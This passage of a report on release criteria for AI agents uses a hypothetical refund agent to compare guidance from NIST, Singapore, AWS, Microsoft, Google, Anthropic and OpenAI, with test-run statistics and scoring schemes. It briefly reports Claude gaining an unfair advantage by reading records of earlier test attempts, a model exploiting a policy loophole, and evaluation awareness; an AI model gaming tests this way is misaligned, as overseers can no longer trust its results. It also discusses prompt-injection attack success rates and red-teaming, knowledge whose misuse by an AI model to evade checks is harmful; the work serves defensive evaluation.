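A usable criterion would specify the attackers, the effort, the outcome that counts as a failure and the version of the agent. For the shop, it might read like this, with illustrative numbers:

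- Three experienced testers, who know the refund policy, spend two days each attacking the agent by email and may adapt their messages after every reply.
- The model requests a forbidden refund in fewer than 1% of attempts.
- The payment system pays none of the forbidden refunds that the model requests.
- The result applies only to the tested combination of model, instructions and tools, and the shop repeats the test when any of them changes.

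The second and third conditions measure different things. The concept paper likewise includes questions about both preventing prompt injection and limiting the damage once it has happened. The competition suggests that the shop should expect the model to fail occasionally, which makes the limits in the payment system the more important protection. Those limits wouldn't stop a planted instruction that could make the agent reveal a confidential note in its reply, so the shop would need a separate test for that.

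The findings on transfer also mean that the shop's test emails should include attacks that have beaten robust models, because attacks that worked only on weak models would be an easy test for a robust one. If the shop later switches to a cheaper and less robust model, the earlier pass is very little evidence that the new model will resist attacks.

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore has gone further than NIST in writing guidance specifically for agents. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Like NIST's framework, it is voluntary, but it is more specific about checks before deployment. It recommends that organisations test whether the agent completes its task, follows policy and calls its tools correctly. They should repeat these tests, use varied data, and cover the whole workflow as well as its individual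 parts. The framework also recommends a staged rollout, starting with a small share of users or cases and expanding only if the results hold.

This would rule out launching the refund agent based on five sample emails, and it would prompt the shop to look for skipped eligibility checks. Singapore still leaves the shop to choose the number of runs and the acceptable failure rate, so a company that wants a pass mark faces much the same problem as under NIST's framework.

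### The release decision for the refund agent

The shop can follow NIST's advice to weigh risks against benefits to get a starting figure for the error rate it can accept. Suppose it receives 2,000 refund emails a month and spends $4 of staff time on each, for a total of $8,000. The agent costs $1,000 a month to run, and each wrong payment loses $80 on average. If employees made no mistakes, the agent would save money as long as it made wrong payments on less than about 4.4% of emails.

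That break-even point would be a poor release threshold because it leaves out customers whose valid claims the agent refuses. Their losses don't appear in the shop's accounts. NIST's call to involve interested parties helps here because customers might object to an error rate that the finance department accepts. The average also doesn't show the risk of large losses in a single night, which a daily cap on refunds would limit better than a lower average error rate.

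After working through all four functions, the shop would have a named owner, a list of risks, test results and a recorded decision. It would still have to settle these questions itself:

- What error rate is acceptable for wrong payments, and what rate for wrongful refusals?
- How many test runs are enough to show that the agent meets those rates?
- Above what amount does a person approve the refund, and how many requests can that person review carefully in a day?
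- How quickly must an employee be able to stop the agent?
- Who can approve a launch when the agent has missed a threshold, and does that person's bonus depend on launching?

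## The readiness guidance of Amazon, Microsoft and Google

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google sell the platforms that many agents run on, and their guidance on taking agents into production goes into more engineering detail than NIST's. None of them specifies an acceptable error rate. They differ mainly in focus, with AWS concentrating on the system's design and how freely the agent acts, Microsoft largely on the company using the agent, and Google on the release process.

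### AWS: 150 practices and four scopes

AWS publishes general design advice for cloud systems, the Well-Architected Framework, and supplements it with guides to particular technologies, called lenses. It added a section on agents to its generative AI lens in November 2025, according to AWS's *Document revisions* (2025), and now also has a separate lens for agents. AWS's *Appendix A* lists the agent lens's 150 best practices under 41 questions and six pillars: operational excellence, security, reliability, performance efficiency, cost optimisation and sustainability.

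AWS rates 90 of the 150 practices as high-risk, which is too many for a minimum set. Of those, 35 come from the performance, cost and sustainability pillars. AWS gives streaming replies quickly a high rating but handling errors in tool calls only a medium one, even though the refund agent's errors include a payment that times out. The practices also overlap. Tracing, for example, appears once under operations, once under security and twice under reliability.

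Some of the practices translate easily into readiness criteria. One with a high rating is idempotent execution, which means that repeating a request has the same effect as making it once. To guard against double payments after a time-out, the shop could give every refund a unique number that the payment system accepts only once. A reviewer would then send the same refund request twice, and the agent would pass if the payment provider's records showed a single payment.

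AWS's *Design principles* requires a description of an agent's role, limits on its scope and measurable outcomes before the agent ships. AWS also calls for explicit gates, with subject-matter experts validating the agent. At the shop, those experts would be the employees who now handle refunds. AWS's *Conclusion* recommends starting with the high-risk practices and then holding regular reviews.

AWS's other framework ties security controls to how much an agent may do unprompted. In *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, AWS separates agency, the range of actions an agent is able and permitted to take, from autonomy, the degree to which it acts without a person. An agent that can change many systems but needs approval for every change has high agency and low autonomy. The matrix has four scopes, shown here with versions of the refund agent:

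- **Scope 1, no agency.** The agent looks up the order and recommends a refund, and an employee makes the payment.
- **Scope 2, prescribed agency.** The agent prepares the refund and pays it once an employee approves.
- **Scope 3, supervised agency.** A person starts the task, and the agent completes it without further approval.
- **Scope 4, full agency.** The agent starts work by itself when something happens, such as the arrival of an email.

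The controls become more demanding with each scope. For Scope 2, AWS wants companies to train approvers and have them use multi-factor authentication. Approvals should be cryptographically signed and expire after a set time. For Scope 3, AWS wants boundaries fixed at the start, live monitoring, a record of normal behaviour and automatic kill switches. For Scope 4, it adds a tamper-proof human override and a mechanism that halts the agent when confidence drops.

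The refund agent is hard to assign to one of AWS's four scopes. An incoming email starts it, which suggests Scope 4. But AWS lets a Scope 3 agent start from a workflow that people manage, and a support mailbox could count as one. The agent also has few tools and needs no approval, so its agency is low and its autonomy is high. AWS acknowledges that the two levels can differ, but each scope pairs equal levels. If the shop chooses a scope by autonomy, it may end up with controls meant for agents that can reach far more systems.

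AWS advises companies to start in Scope 1 or 2 and move to higher scopes as they gain experience. It also suggests automatically returning an agent to a lower scope when something looks wrong. The shop could require the agent to switch to employee approval whenever refunds in one hour exceed twice those in the busiest normal hour. To test this, a reviewer would send enough valid refund requests in the staging environment to exceed that limit, then check that the agent asks for approval instead of issuing more refunds.

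### Microsoft: controls for agents and a scale for companies

Microsoft's Cloud Adoption Framework divides work on agents into planning, governing and securing, building, and managing, as Microsoft's *AI agent adoption* explains. The second step contains most of the conditions for release. In *Governance and security for AI agents across the organization*, Microsoft tells companies to do the following, among other things:

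- Attack every agent in a test before production, and again after significant updates.
- Make a named role accountable for approving deployments.
- Give each agent its own identity and an entry in a register that shows its owner, purpose and access.
- Decide in advance how to disable the agent quickly and preserve its logs.
- Keep public-facing agents away from internal business data.

Microsoft doesn't specify how many attacks to run or what success rate is acceptable, so a token test would satisfy the first item. The last item could rule out the refund agent, because anyone can email it and it reads the order database, which most shops would regard as internal. The shop could comply by building a separate service that returns only the orders of the customer who emailed, so that the agent never connects to the main database.

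For the period after launch, Microsoft's *Manage AI agents across your organization* recommends further red teaming, quarterly reviews to retire unused agents, and controls that can pause external agents and tools. It also recommends introducing agents in a few business units before expanding.

Microsoft's Agentic AI Adoption Maturity Model is a different kind of document, which rates a company on five pillars: AI strategy and experience, business strategy, governance and security, technology and data, and organisation and culture. Each pillar has five maturity levels. In Microsoft's *Pillar 3*, on governance and security, they run roughly as follows:

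- **100, Initial.** The company has no rules specific to AI, and nobody clearly owns the agents.
- **200, Repeatable.** It has some policies and security reviews but applies them inconsistently.
- **300, Defined.** It enforces documented standards, keeps a central register and classifies agents by purpose, criticality and autonomy.
- **400, Capable.** It matches controls to risk, automates some of them and monitors continuously.
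- **500, Efficient.** It predicts risks and keeps adapting its controls.

Microsoft's *How to use the agentic AI adoption maturity model* tells companies to rate themselves by picking the level closest to their "observable reality", based on what is consistently true rather than on isolated examples. It also tells them to rate each pillar separately and avoid an overall score, which could hide a serious gap. This is sensible advice, but Microsoft doesn't specify what documents would prove a level or who outside the company should check it.

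The governance pillar does include one exercise for a single agent before release, a "risk radar" session in which a team lists what could go wrong, rates each risk by impact and likelihood, and agrees on actions for the top two or three. Microsoft's worked example is a customer-service agent that handles email, chat and voice. One of its most serious risks is that the agent invents an answer instead of passing the case to a person. The example's eight risks don't include a wrong payment or a hostile email, so a shop that copied the list would miss the failures most likely to cost it money. The exercise can still cover these failures if someone in the session raises them.

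### Google: a test suite that can stop the release

The central rule of Google's whitepaper *Prototype to Production* (2025) is that no version of an agent should reach users before it has passed an evaluation of its quality and safety. A team can apply the rule by hand, with one engineer running the tests and a colleague comparing the results with those of the current version. It can also set up its release software to block any version that falls below the team's thresholds. Further tests follow in a staging environment, and a product owner typically signs off before production. Google recommends a staged rollout after that.

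This comes closer to a pass-or-fail criterion than most of the advice from AWS or Microsoft, and a team can prove it has met the criterion with a test report that another engineer can read. However, the gate's value depends on the quality of the tests. The refund agent would pass if the shop's suite consisted only of the five emails from the management demonstration.

### Assessing the agent and assessing the organisation

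In Microsoft's *Agent Readiness Framework*, "agent readiness" means an organisation's ability to design, deploy and integrate agents at scale, rather than a property of an individual agent. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) sorts published frameworks by what they assess and places Microsoft's maturity model among those that rate organisations. The table applies the same distinction to individual items from the vendors' guidance.

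| Guidance | Items that assess the agent | Items that assess the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, Agentic AI Lens | Success criteria, defence against prompt injection, idempotent execution, rollback | Management of all agents as a portfolio, staff skills, cost reporting |
| AWS, scoping matrix | Limits on actions, kill switch, baseline of normal behaviour | Training for approvers, a process for moving agents to a higher scope |
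| Microsoft, Cloud Adoption Framework | Adversarial tests, separate identity, least privilege | Ownership of governance, register of agents, security training |
| Microsoft, maturity model | The risk radar exercise, which doesn't produce a level | All five levels of all five pillars |
| Google, *Prototype to Production* | Evaluation results, tests in staging | Division of roles between teams, sign-off by a product owner |

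A company can do well in the right-hand column and still release a bad agent. Suppose the shop has reached level 400 for governance, with an AI council, a complete register and automatic alerts. Its refund agent is in the register, has an owner and reports its uptime and error rate. The agent will still pay customers who aren't entitled to a refund if its refund tool doesn't check eligibility. The error rate may look excellent, because a payment that goes through isn't counted as an error.

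Conversely, a shop with two developers and no AI policy would be at level 100 even if it had tested its one agent on thousands of emails and built strict limits into the payment system.

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes maturity models such as Microsoft's as process models, which measure whether governance activities exist and how widely a company has adopted them. The paper promotes a maturity model of its own, but the description fits Microsoft's levels. Microsoft itself warns companies at level 200 against "governance theater", in which formal processes add work without making agents safer.

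A minimum set of criteria still needs a few organisational items, because a test result describes one version of an agent on one day. Telukunta and colleagues argue that approving software no longer certifies its behaviour when that behaviour depends on open-ended inputs, memory and other agents. When the model provider changes the underlying model, somebody at the shop has to notice, repeat the tests and have the authority to switch the agent off. Microsoft's *Pillar 5* gives that authority to an operations and support lead, who decides when to pause, roll back or retire an agent. Microsoft also lists leaders visibly using AI in their own work as a sign of high maturity, but that is a much weaker indicator of whether the next refund will be correct.

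### Three verdicts on the refund agent

The refund agent has been tried on only five sample emails, so it fails under all three vendors' guidance. AWS asks for written success criteria and expert validation, Microsoft for an adversarial test and Google for an evaluation, and the agent has none of these. Once the shop has fixed those gaps, the three vendors' guidance leads to different verdicts.

Under AWS's guidance, the agent would start by recommending refunds or by paying them only after an employee approves. The shop would keep most of its savings even with employee approval. In the earlier example, it spent $8,000 a month on 2,000 refund emails, and the agent cost $1,000 a month. If approving a prepared refund takes $1 of staff time instead of $4, the shop saves $5,000 a month before the cost of errors, compared with $7,000 if nobody approves anything. Later, the shop could adopt the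 tiers that AWS recommends, in which low-risk actions go ahead, medium-risk ones notify an employee and high-risk ones wait for approval. AWS leaves the shop to decide whether a $60 refund is low or medium risk.

Microsoft's governance guidance does not require a person to approve individual payments, so an agent that had passed its adversarial tests, and whose deployment the accountable person had approved, could issue $200 refunds by itself from the first day. But Microsoft's rule on public-facing agents would keep it out of production until the shop had separated customers' orders from its internal data. Following the maturity model, the shop would assign owners, start logging and write an incident procedure, but the model would not determine whether the agent was ready for production.

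Under Google's guidance, the agent starts paying refunds for a small share of the emails if it clears the evaluation thresholds and the product owner agrees. Starting small limits the damage from a fault that the tests missed, but the affected customers still get wrong payments or wrongful refusals. Employee approval would stop some of those errors before they reached customers, if the employees read what they approve.

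The shop could combine the three measures. A cautious launch would separate the data, run the evaluation and then let the agent handle a small share of emails, with an employee approving every refund. Dropping the approvals would be a second release with its own threshold.

### How much of the advice is a shopping list

A vendor that defines readiness has an incentive to define it as owning the vendor's products. Microsoft's governance guidance has 28 numbered recommendations, which makes it possible to count:

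- Seven name a Microsoft product as a way to meet the recommendation. They cover the register of agents, agent identity, policy enforcement, monitoring, data access, threat detection and security alerts.
- Four more mention Azure, Microsoft's cloud, without naming a specific product for the job.
- The other 17 name no Microsoft product.

By this count, a quarter of the recommendations point to a purchase. The count overstates the problem because other suppliers could meet the same requirements, and Microsoft accepts that a small company can track its agents by hand. But it also understates the problem, because each of the six groups of recommendations ends with a list of Microsoft tools. For instance, the recommendation to run adversarial tests names no product, but the list below it includes an instruction to enforce the use of Microsoft's AI Red Teaming Agent.

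Microsoft's maturity model has a subtler bias toward agents. At the highest level of its culture pillar, a company "operates as an agent-first enterprise", and one of the steps up from the lowest level is to explore Microsoft 365 Copilot. A company that weighed the alternatives, as NIST advises, and chose a web form over an agent would not rise on this scale. Microsoft does recommend fixed rules for predictable tasks in its advice on managing agents, but to reduce costs.

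Resellers can take this further. SoftwareOne's *AI Governance Maturity Model* offers a self-assessment with four stages, and its "path to good" consists of two Microsoft products, Agent 365 and Microsoft 365 E7. It invites customers to use their results to make the case for buying the two products.

AWS's list looks more neutral. None of its 150 practice titles names an AWS product, and several of the practices, such as avoiding unnecessary model calls, would reduce what customers spend.

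### What the vendors can offer

The vendors first appeal to their experience. AWS says that the design principles behind its generative AI guidance come from supporting thousands of customer implementations. Microsoft calls itself "Customer Zero" in *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* because it tests its tools and governance on its own workforce first. It holds its internal agents to parts of an existing minimum standard, including an inventory, activity logs and isolation between sets of data. A vendor with thousands of customers can recognise a pattern where one shop might see a single double payment in a year and put it down to bad luck.

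But the guidance doesn't report those failures. AWS gives each practice a risk rating but not the number of incidents behind it, so readers can't tell which practices are based on real losses and which on reasoning about what might go wrong. Agreement with OWASP's lists is not fully independent support either, because Matt Saner, who co-wrote AWS's scoping matrix, also sits on a review board for OWASP's work on agents.

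The second argument, that vendors can build controls into the platform, is stronger because default settings protect even the teams that have never read a checklist. AWS describes a "security box" outside the agent that applies fixed rules to everything passing between the agent and the outside world. Microsoft considers it a common failing to leave policies as guidance only, because compliance then depends on each person's behaviour. It recommends templates that give every new agent the required security controls and logging from the start.

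For the refund agent, a platform could supply a separate identity, a log of every tool call and a pause button, all of which would be hard for a small shop to build well. It wouldn't come with the shop's own rules, under which sale items are not refundable and three $200 refunds on one $600 order are not allowed. The shop would have to write and test those rules itself.

The shop should also check which protections are on by default, since a vendor may describe a control that customers have to turn on themselves. A reviewer could create a new agent from the platform's standard template, change nothing, and try to read an order, call an unapproved tool and pause the agent halfway through a task. If the unapproved call goes through or leaves no record, the shop has to configure the missing control before launch.

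## What AI labs ask of agents, and how many test runs are enough

Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models many agents run on, both advise agent builders. Like the cloud vendors, they leave the acceptable error rate to the builder, but they explain how to write tests that measure an agent's error rate. A team can then calculate how many runs it needs before a result with no failures is meaningful evidence that the agent is reliable.

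### When to build an agent and how to limit it

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* begins with whether a job needs an agent. It recommends agents for work that requires judgment, has rules too complicated to maintain, or depends on free text. Otherwise, fixed rules may be enough. Refund approval is one of the guide's examples, so the refund agent meets this condition.

The guide predates the current models (its examples of advanced models are o1 and o3-mini), and OpenAI added another guide, on governing agents, in February 2026. The older guide's advice on tools still applies. A team rates each tool as low, medium or high risk, depending on whether it can change data, whether the change is reversible, which permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Looking up an order would be low risk, while issuing a refund would probably be high risk. OpenAI suggests that the agent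 pause for a check or hand over to a person before using a high-risk tool.

The pause matters because, by default, agents built with OpenAI's software kit keep working while safety checks run. This saves time, but a refund could go out before a failed check interrupts the agent. A reviewer could test for this by slowing the check down by ten seconds and confirming that no payment goes out in the meantime.

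OpenAI says a person should take over when an agent has failed too many times or is about to do something high-risk, such as issuing a large refund. It says high-risk actions need oversight "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but doesn't specify how large a refund has to be to count as high-risk or how a team would measure its confidence.

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (August 2025) lists five principles: human control, transparency, alignment with what users expect, privacy and security. They are too general to check, but Anthropic illustrates them with its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, it can read files without asking but needs approval to change anything. Users can give it standing permission for routine tasks they trust it with.

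Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) updates the framework with more specific permissions. For each action, a user can choose "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The shop could always allow the agent to read the customer's own order, require approval for refunds and block changes to delivery addresses. Claude Code also has a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start, to reduce the approval fatigue that NIST also warns about. That helps with a long coding task, but the shop would gain little from it because a refund has only one step worth approving.

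Anthropic divides an agent into the model, its instructions and guardrails, its tools, and the environment it runs in. A weakness in any of these can undermine the others. A new model can also need new instructions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has separate advice on approvals and on instructions written for earlier models, because Fable 5.2 behaves differently in some respects.

### Building the test set

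Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026), the most practical of these documents, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. The refund agent has no production failures before launch, but the shop can write tasks from disputed refunds and its employees' past mistakes.

Two experts should independently agree on whether an attempt at a task has passed. The shop could ask two support employees to mark each test email "refund" or "refuse". If they disagree, the email or the refund policy is ambiguous, and the shop should settle that before it tests the agent. Anthropic also recommends testing both sides of a behaviour, so the set needs some emails that deserve a refund and some that deserve a refusal.

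Anthropic's example of a customer-service test happens to be a refund for a frustrated customer. It combines several graders, which are the checks that score an attempt:

- Code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund has gone through.
- Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than $100 and sent a confirmation.
- A language model judges whether the reply showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and relied on the actual policy.
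- The conversation takes no more than ten turns.

Anthropic's guide also advises teams to grade the result rather than the path, because agents often find valid approaches that the test designers did not anticipate. That seems to conflict with Mohammadi's finding that skipped eligibility checks show up only in the steps. The refund example suggests a compromise, since it requires the identity check as part of doing the job properly but lets the agent look things up in any order. The shop should treat the eligibility check the same way.

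Partial credit is useful during development, but in a release gate the shop should count a run as a success only if every essential check passes. Anthropic recommends partial credit because an agent that identifies the problem but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Under that scoring, though, an agent could earn most of the points with a polite, well-explained reply and still pay the wrong amount.

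The tests can be wrong too. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader marked 96.12 as wrong when the reference answer was 96.124991…. Its score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup. In another test, the same model failed a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Anthropic considers this a limitation of the test, but a shop whose agent found loopholes in its refund policy might count that as a failure.

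Anthropic expects a pass rate of nearly 100% on regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it did before. This is the closest either lab's advice comes to a pass mark. Anthropic expects low scores at first on tests of new abilities. Once the agent passes them all, these tests can no longer measure improvement.

### What the labs test before their own releases

When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and known risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, describes agent tests of whether the model helps people misuse coding and computer-use agents, whether it runs influence operations by itself, and how well it resists prompt injection. Anthropic ran the same kinds of test on Claude Opus 5 in July. The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has sections on influence campaigns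 and prompt injection, as the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show.

In the summary of the September card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests at rates comparable to recent Claude models. The thresholds in that summary concern dangerous capabilities, such as those relevant to chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests in agentic settings, such as requests to help commit fraud, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results compare a model with earlier ones and don't set a minimum standard, so a model can be safer than its predecessor and still fail too often for a particular job.

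Like NIST, the labs reasonably leave out everyday error rates, because the tolerable rate depends on the job. But the agent tests in a system card mostly involve someone who asks the agent to help cause harm or plants instructions for it, not honest emails, so the shop can't treat the card as evidence that its own agent is ready.

In a correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), made six days after publication, OpenAI states that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It adds that readers should also consider the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring, and its findings on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

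### How many deployed agents have published safety tests

Few companies publish even this much about the agents they sell. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents as they stood on 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for business workflows. The team screened 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that were publicly available, could act with little supervision, and had either wide public interest or a major company behind them.

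- Four agents have a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.
- For 25 of the 30, the developer discloses no results from internal safety tests.
- For 23, there is no public information about testing by a third party. The team found such testing documented for only three.
- Of 240 entries on safety (eight for each agent), 135 are empty. The share is highest for the business platforms, at 66%.

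Developers of nine agents publish capability scores. Safety reporting is also sparse for the agents that act most independently. AI Agent Index's *Further Details* puts 13 of the 30 agents at frontier levels of autonomy, and only the four named above disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by concentrating on the underlying model. Testing only the model leaves out the agent's tools, memory and policies, which also affect its safety.

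An empty entry means the team found nothing public, so some of these companies may have run tests and kept the results private. The team gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30. The team also chose well-known products rather than a random sample, and excluded agents built for a single job, like the refund agent.

The shop might still build its agent on one of the platforms in the Index. HubSpot's Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tried to break into the system, but doesn't give the method or the results. A shop that uses such a platform has to produce most of the evidence itself.

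### Success once and success every time

Developers summarise repeated runs with two measures that have confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass^k, with a caret, is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, then:

- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds in 95% of runs is practically certain to succeed at least once in ten runs, but its chance of succeeding in all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

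| Success per run | At least one of 10 | All 10 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% | practically 0% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

By pass@k, an agent that fails half the time looks almost as good as one that fails once in a hundred runs. In *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, Brooker (2026), who works on agent safety at AWS, mocks the "exponentially better results" that come from allowing more attempts. Pass@k makes sense when someone can check the attempts before using one. A programmer, for example, can ask for ten versions of a function, run the tests and keep one that works. The shop can't pay ten refunds and keep the correct one, and Anthropic recommends pass^k for customer-facing agents.

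A team should measure pass^k instead of calculating it from an average, because failures can cluster on certain tasks, as they did in the tests by Li and colleagues. If the refund agent always handles 90% of emails correctly and gets the other 10% right half the time, its average is 95%. It would get about 90% of the emails right ten times in a row, not the 60% calculated from that average. The average also wouldn't show that all the failures affect one group of customers, perhaps those who return part of an order.

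Pass@k is the right measure for the shop's prompt injection tests, since an attacker can keep trying until one email works. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers a Gray Swan test in which attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

The measured success rate of attacks can rise sharply with more attempts. VentureBeat reports that attacks on an older model, Opus 4.6, without extra safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, attackers would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth. The slower rise probably means that some scenarios were easy to break while others took many attempts, so the first-try rate alone would have been a poor guide to either group.

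### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the refund agent completes every test run without a failure. Its true failure rate is not necessarily zero, because an agent that fails occasionally can have a lucky streak. The question is how high the rate could be before such a streak becomes implausible:

1. Call the failure rate f. The chance that a single run is clean is 1 − f.
2. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − f)ⁿ.
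3. To get 95% confidence, find the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance: (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Take logarithms of both sides: n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
5. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f. So n × f ≈ 3, and f ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the shop can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. At a 1% rate, the agent would still mishandle 50 of the next 5,000 emails, which would cost $4,000 at the $80 per wrong payment in the earlier example.

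The 1% is an upper bound, so the true failure rate may be far lower. The 95% describes the method, in that about one in twenty agents that fail 1% of the time would still get through 300 runs without a failure.

The approximation is poor for very small tests, but the exact formula in step 3 still works. For the five sample emails that impressed the shop's management, it gives an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. For fifty clean runs, the upper end of Anthropic's suggested starting set, the bound is about 6%. Anthropic recommends such small sets for early development, when each change tends to have a large effect. A release decision needs more runs, about 3,000 clean ones to show a failure rate below 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%.

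The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent run, the same calculation shows that the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 2.3%. The rate could be higher for new kinds of attack.

A rule that allows no failures also rejects some good agents. An agent that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300. The shop could instead allow one failure in 475 runs, which supports the same 1% bound. The same agent would then pass about 92% of the time.

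If the shop repeats the 300-run test until the agent passes, its release gate becomes pass@k. An agent that fails 1% of the time has an even chance of passing at least one of 14 such tests without a single failure. If the developers change the agent after a failure, they should restart the count from zero.

### When runs are related

The rule of three assumes that every run is an independent draw from the emails the agent will face. Suppose the shop reaches 300 runs by running 15 emails 20 times each. If the agent's result on a given email never varied, the shop would have only 15 independent results, and the bound would be 18% instead of 1%.

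Real agents fall somewhere in between. Survey statisticians handle the same problem, for example when they interview several people from one household, by calculating an effective sample size:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of runs per email, and r is the correlation between runs of the same email, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always identical). With 300 runs, 20 per email and a correlation of 0.5, the shop has about 29 effective runs and a bound of roughly 10%. The shop can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures, so it would have to use results from earlier versions that did fail.

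This also affects the sample criterion from the start, which requires that the agent never pay before checking eligibility over 20 runs of each of 200 emails. The 4,000 clean runs would give a bound of 0.075% if they were all independent, but only 1.5% if the repeats added no information. With a fixed budget, new emails lower the bound more than repeats do, but the shop still needs some repeats to measure consistency.

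Different test emails can be related too. If a developer writes one complaint about a broken parcel and asks a language model for 299 variations, an agent that handles the first will probably handle most of the others. None of them will test how it handles a gift bought by someone else or an order paid for in two currencies.

Test runs may also not be independent if they share an environment. Anthropic gives the example of a memory shortage that makes several runs fail together. It also found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the record of earlier attempts. Anthropic recommends starting every run from a clean environment. For the shop, this means resetting the order database before each run and using a copy of the payment system, since tests can cause incidents.

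### Deciding when to drop approvals

The shop can use the same arithmetic to measure the confidence that OpenAI asks for. It launches with an employee approving every refund and records each time the employee corrects the agent. At 2,000 emails a month, collecting 300 decisions would take less than five days. If none needed correcting, the shop could let the agent handle refunds under, say, $30 by itself. Larger refunds might wait for 3,000 decisions without a correction, which would take about six weeks.

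These emails come from real customers, so the mix is more realistic than in a test the developers wrote. But the mix can change. A quiet week in November won't include many requests to return unwanted presents, which are common in January. Related cases are also a problem here, for instance if one faulty product accounts for half of the week's emails.

The record also depends on the employee noticing mistakes. To measure this, the shop could add 20 wrong refunds to the queue and block payment on any the employee approves. If the employee catches 15 of them, the record probably includes only about three-quarters of the agent's errors, and the bound after 300 clean decisions rises from 1% to about 1.3%. If the employee catches none, even a long clean record is not evidence that the agent is accurate.

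## Two attempts to score an agent's readiness

A series of test runs without failures is evidence that an agent meets one criterion, but a release decision has to combine many criteria, including some that no test run covers, such as whether the agent's purpose is documented. Two schemes from 2026 combine them into a single result. AgentStripes (October) gives one released version of an agent a level from 0 to 7. It relies mainly on gates, meaning rules that cap the level regardless of the score. The ProofAgent Index (July) gives an agent a score from 0 to 100. It relies mainly on an average, although some defects block release regardless of the average.

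### How AgentStripes calculates a score

AgentStripes, by Naik and colleagues at the company Algen.AI in Bengaluru, covers 40 capabilities in 12 areas, including tool design, human oversight and security. It rates each capability from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong), based on the agent as shipped. A safeguard that users have to switch on, or a rule that exists only in the agent's prompt, earns at most 1. Each result applies to one exact version of the code and lapses with the next release.

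A rating doesn't show how the assessor knows that the capability exists. The developers may have described an approval step without building it, or built one that a setting turns off in production. AgentStripes therefore records an evidence level for each rating, with a credit attached:

| Evidence level | Source of the evidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | None, because the capability could not be assessed | 0 |
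| E1 | Documentation | 0.50 |
| E2 | Code or configuration | 0.70 |
| E3 | The developer's own test runs, checked for integrity | 0.85 |
| E4 | A published test suite that anyone can rerun | 0.95 |
| E5a | Tests in the assessor's own isolated environment | 1.00 |
| E5b | Tests by a party independent of developer and assessor | 1.00 |

Code evidence earns 0.90 for three capabilities that no test run could show, such as a way to report security problems. The ML Test Score, an older checklist for machine-learning systems, similarly gives more credit for automated tests than for manual ones.

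The score then takes four steps:

1. Divide each rating by 3 and multiply it by the evidence credit.
2. Multiply the result by the capability's severity weight, which is 3 for high, 2 for medium and 1 for low.
3. Add up these products, divide by the sum of the weights and multiply by 100.
4. Award one level for every full 12.5 points, up to level 7.

Oddly, under the first step, a strong safeguard that exists only in the documentation scores slightly higher (0.50) than an adequate one that the assessor has found in the code (0.47).

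### The three gates

The gates limit how much such quirks can matter. Each one sets a maximum level:

- **Basics.** The agent needs a documented purpose, instructions for running it, clear tool descriptions and protected secrets, such as passwords. If any of these is rated 0, the agent stays at level 0.
- **Safety.** Six high-severity capabilities must be rated at least 2: limits on how long a run can last, visible failures, protected secrets, control over consequential actions, separation of untrusted text from instructions and, if the agent runs code, isolation of that code. One lower rating holds the agent at level 1.
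- **Demonstration.** Apart from the protection of secrets, the same safety capabilities must also be shown in actual runs. Without runs, the agent can't exceed level 2. The developer's own runs allow up to level 4, a public test suite or the assessor's tests up to level 6, and independent tests level 7.

The final level is the level that matches the agent's score or the lowest of the three maximums, whichever is lower. An agent that received top ratings for everything based on its code alone would score about 71 points, which is enough for level 5, but the demonstration gate would keep it at level 2.

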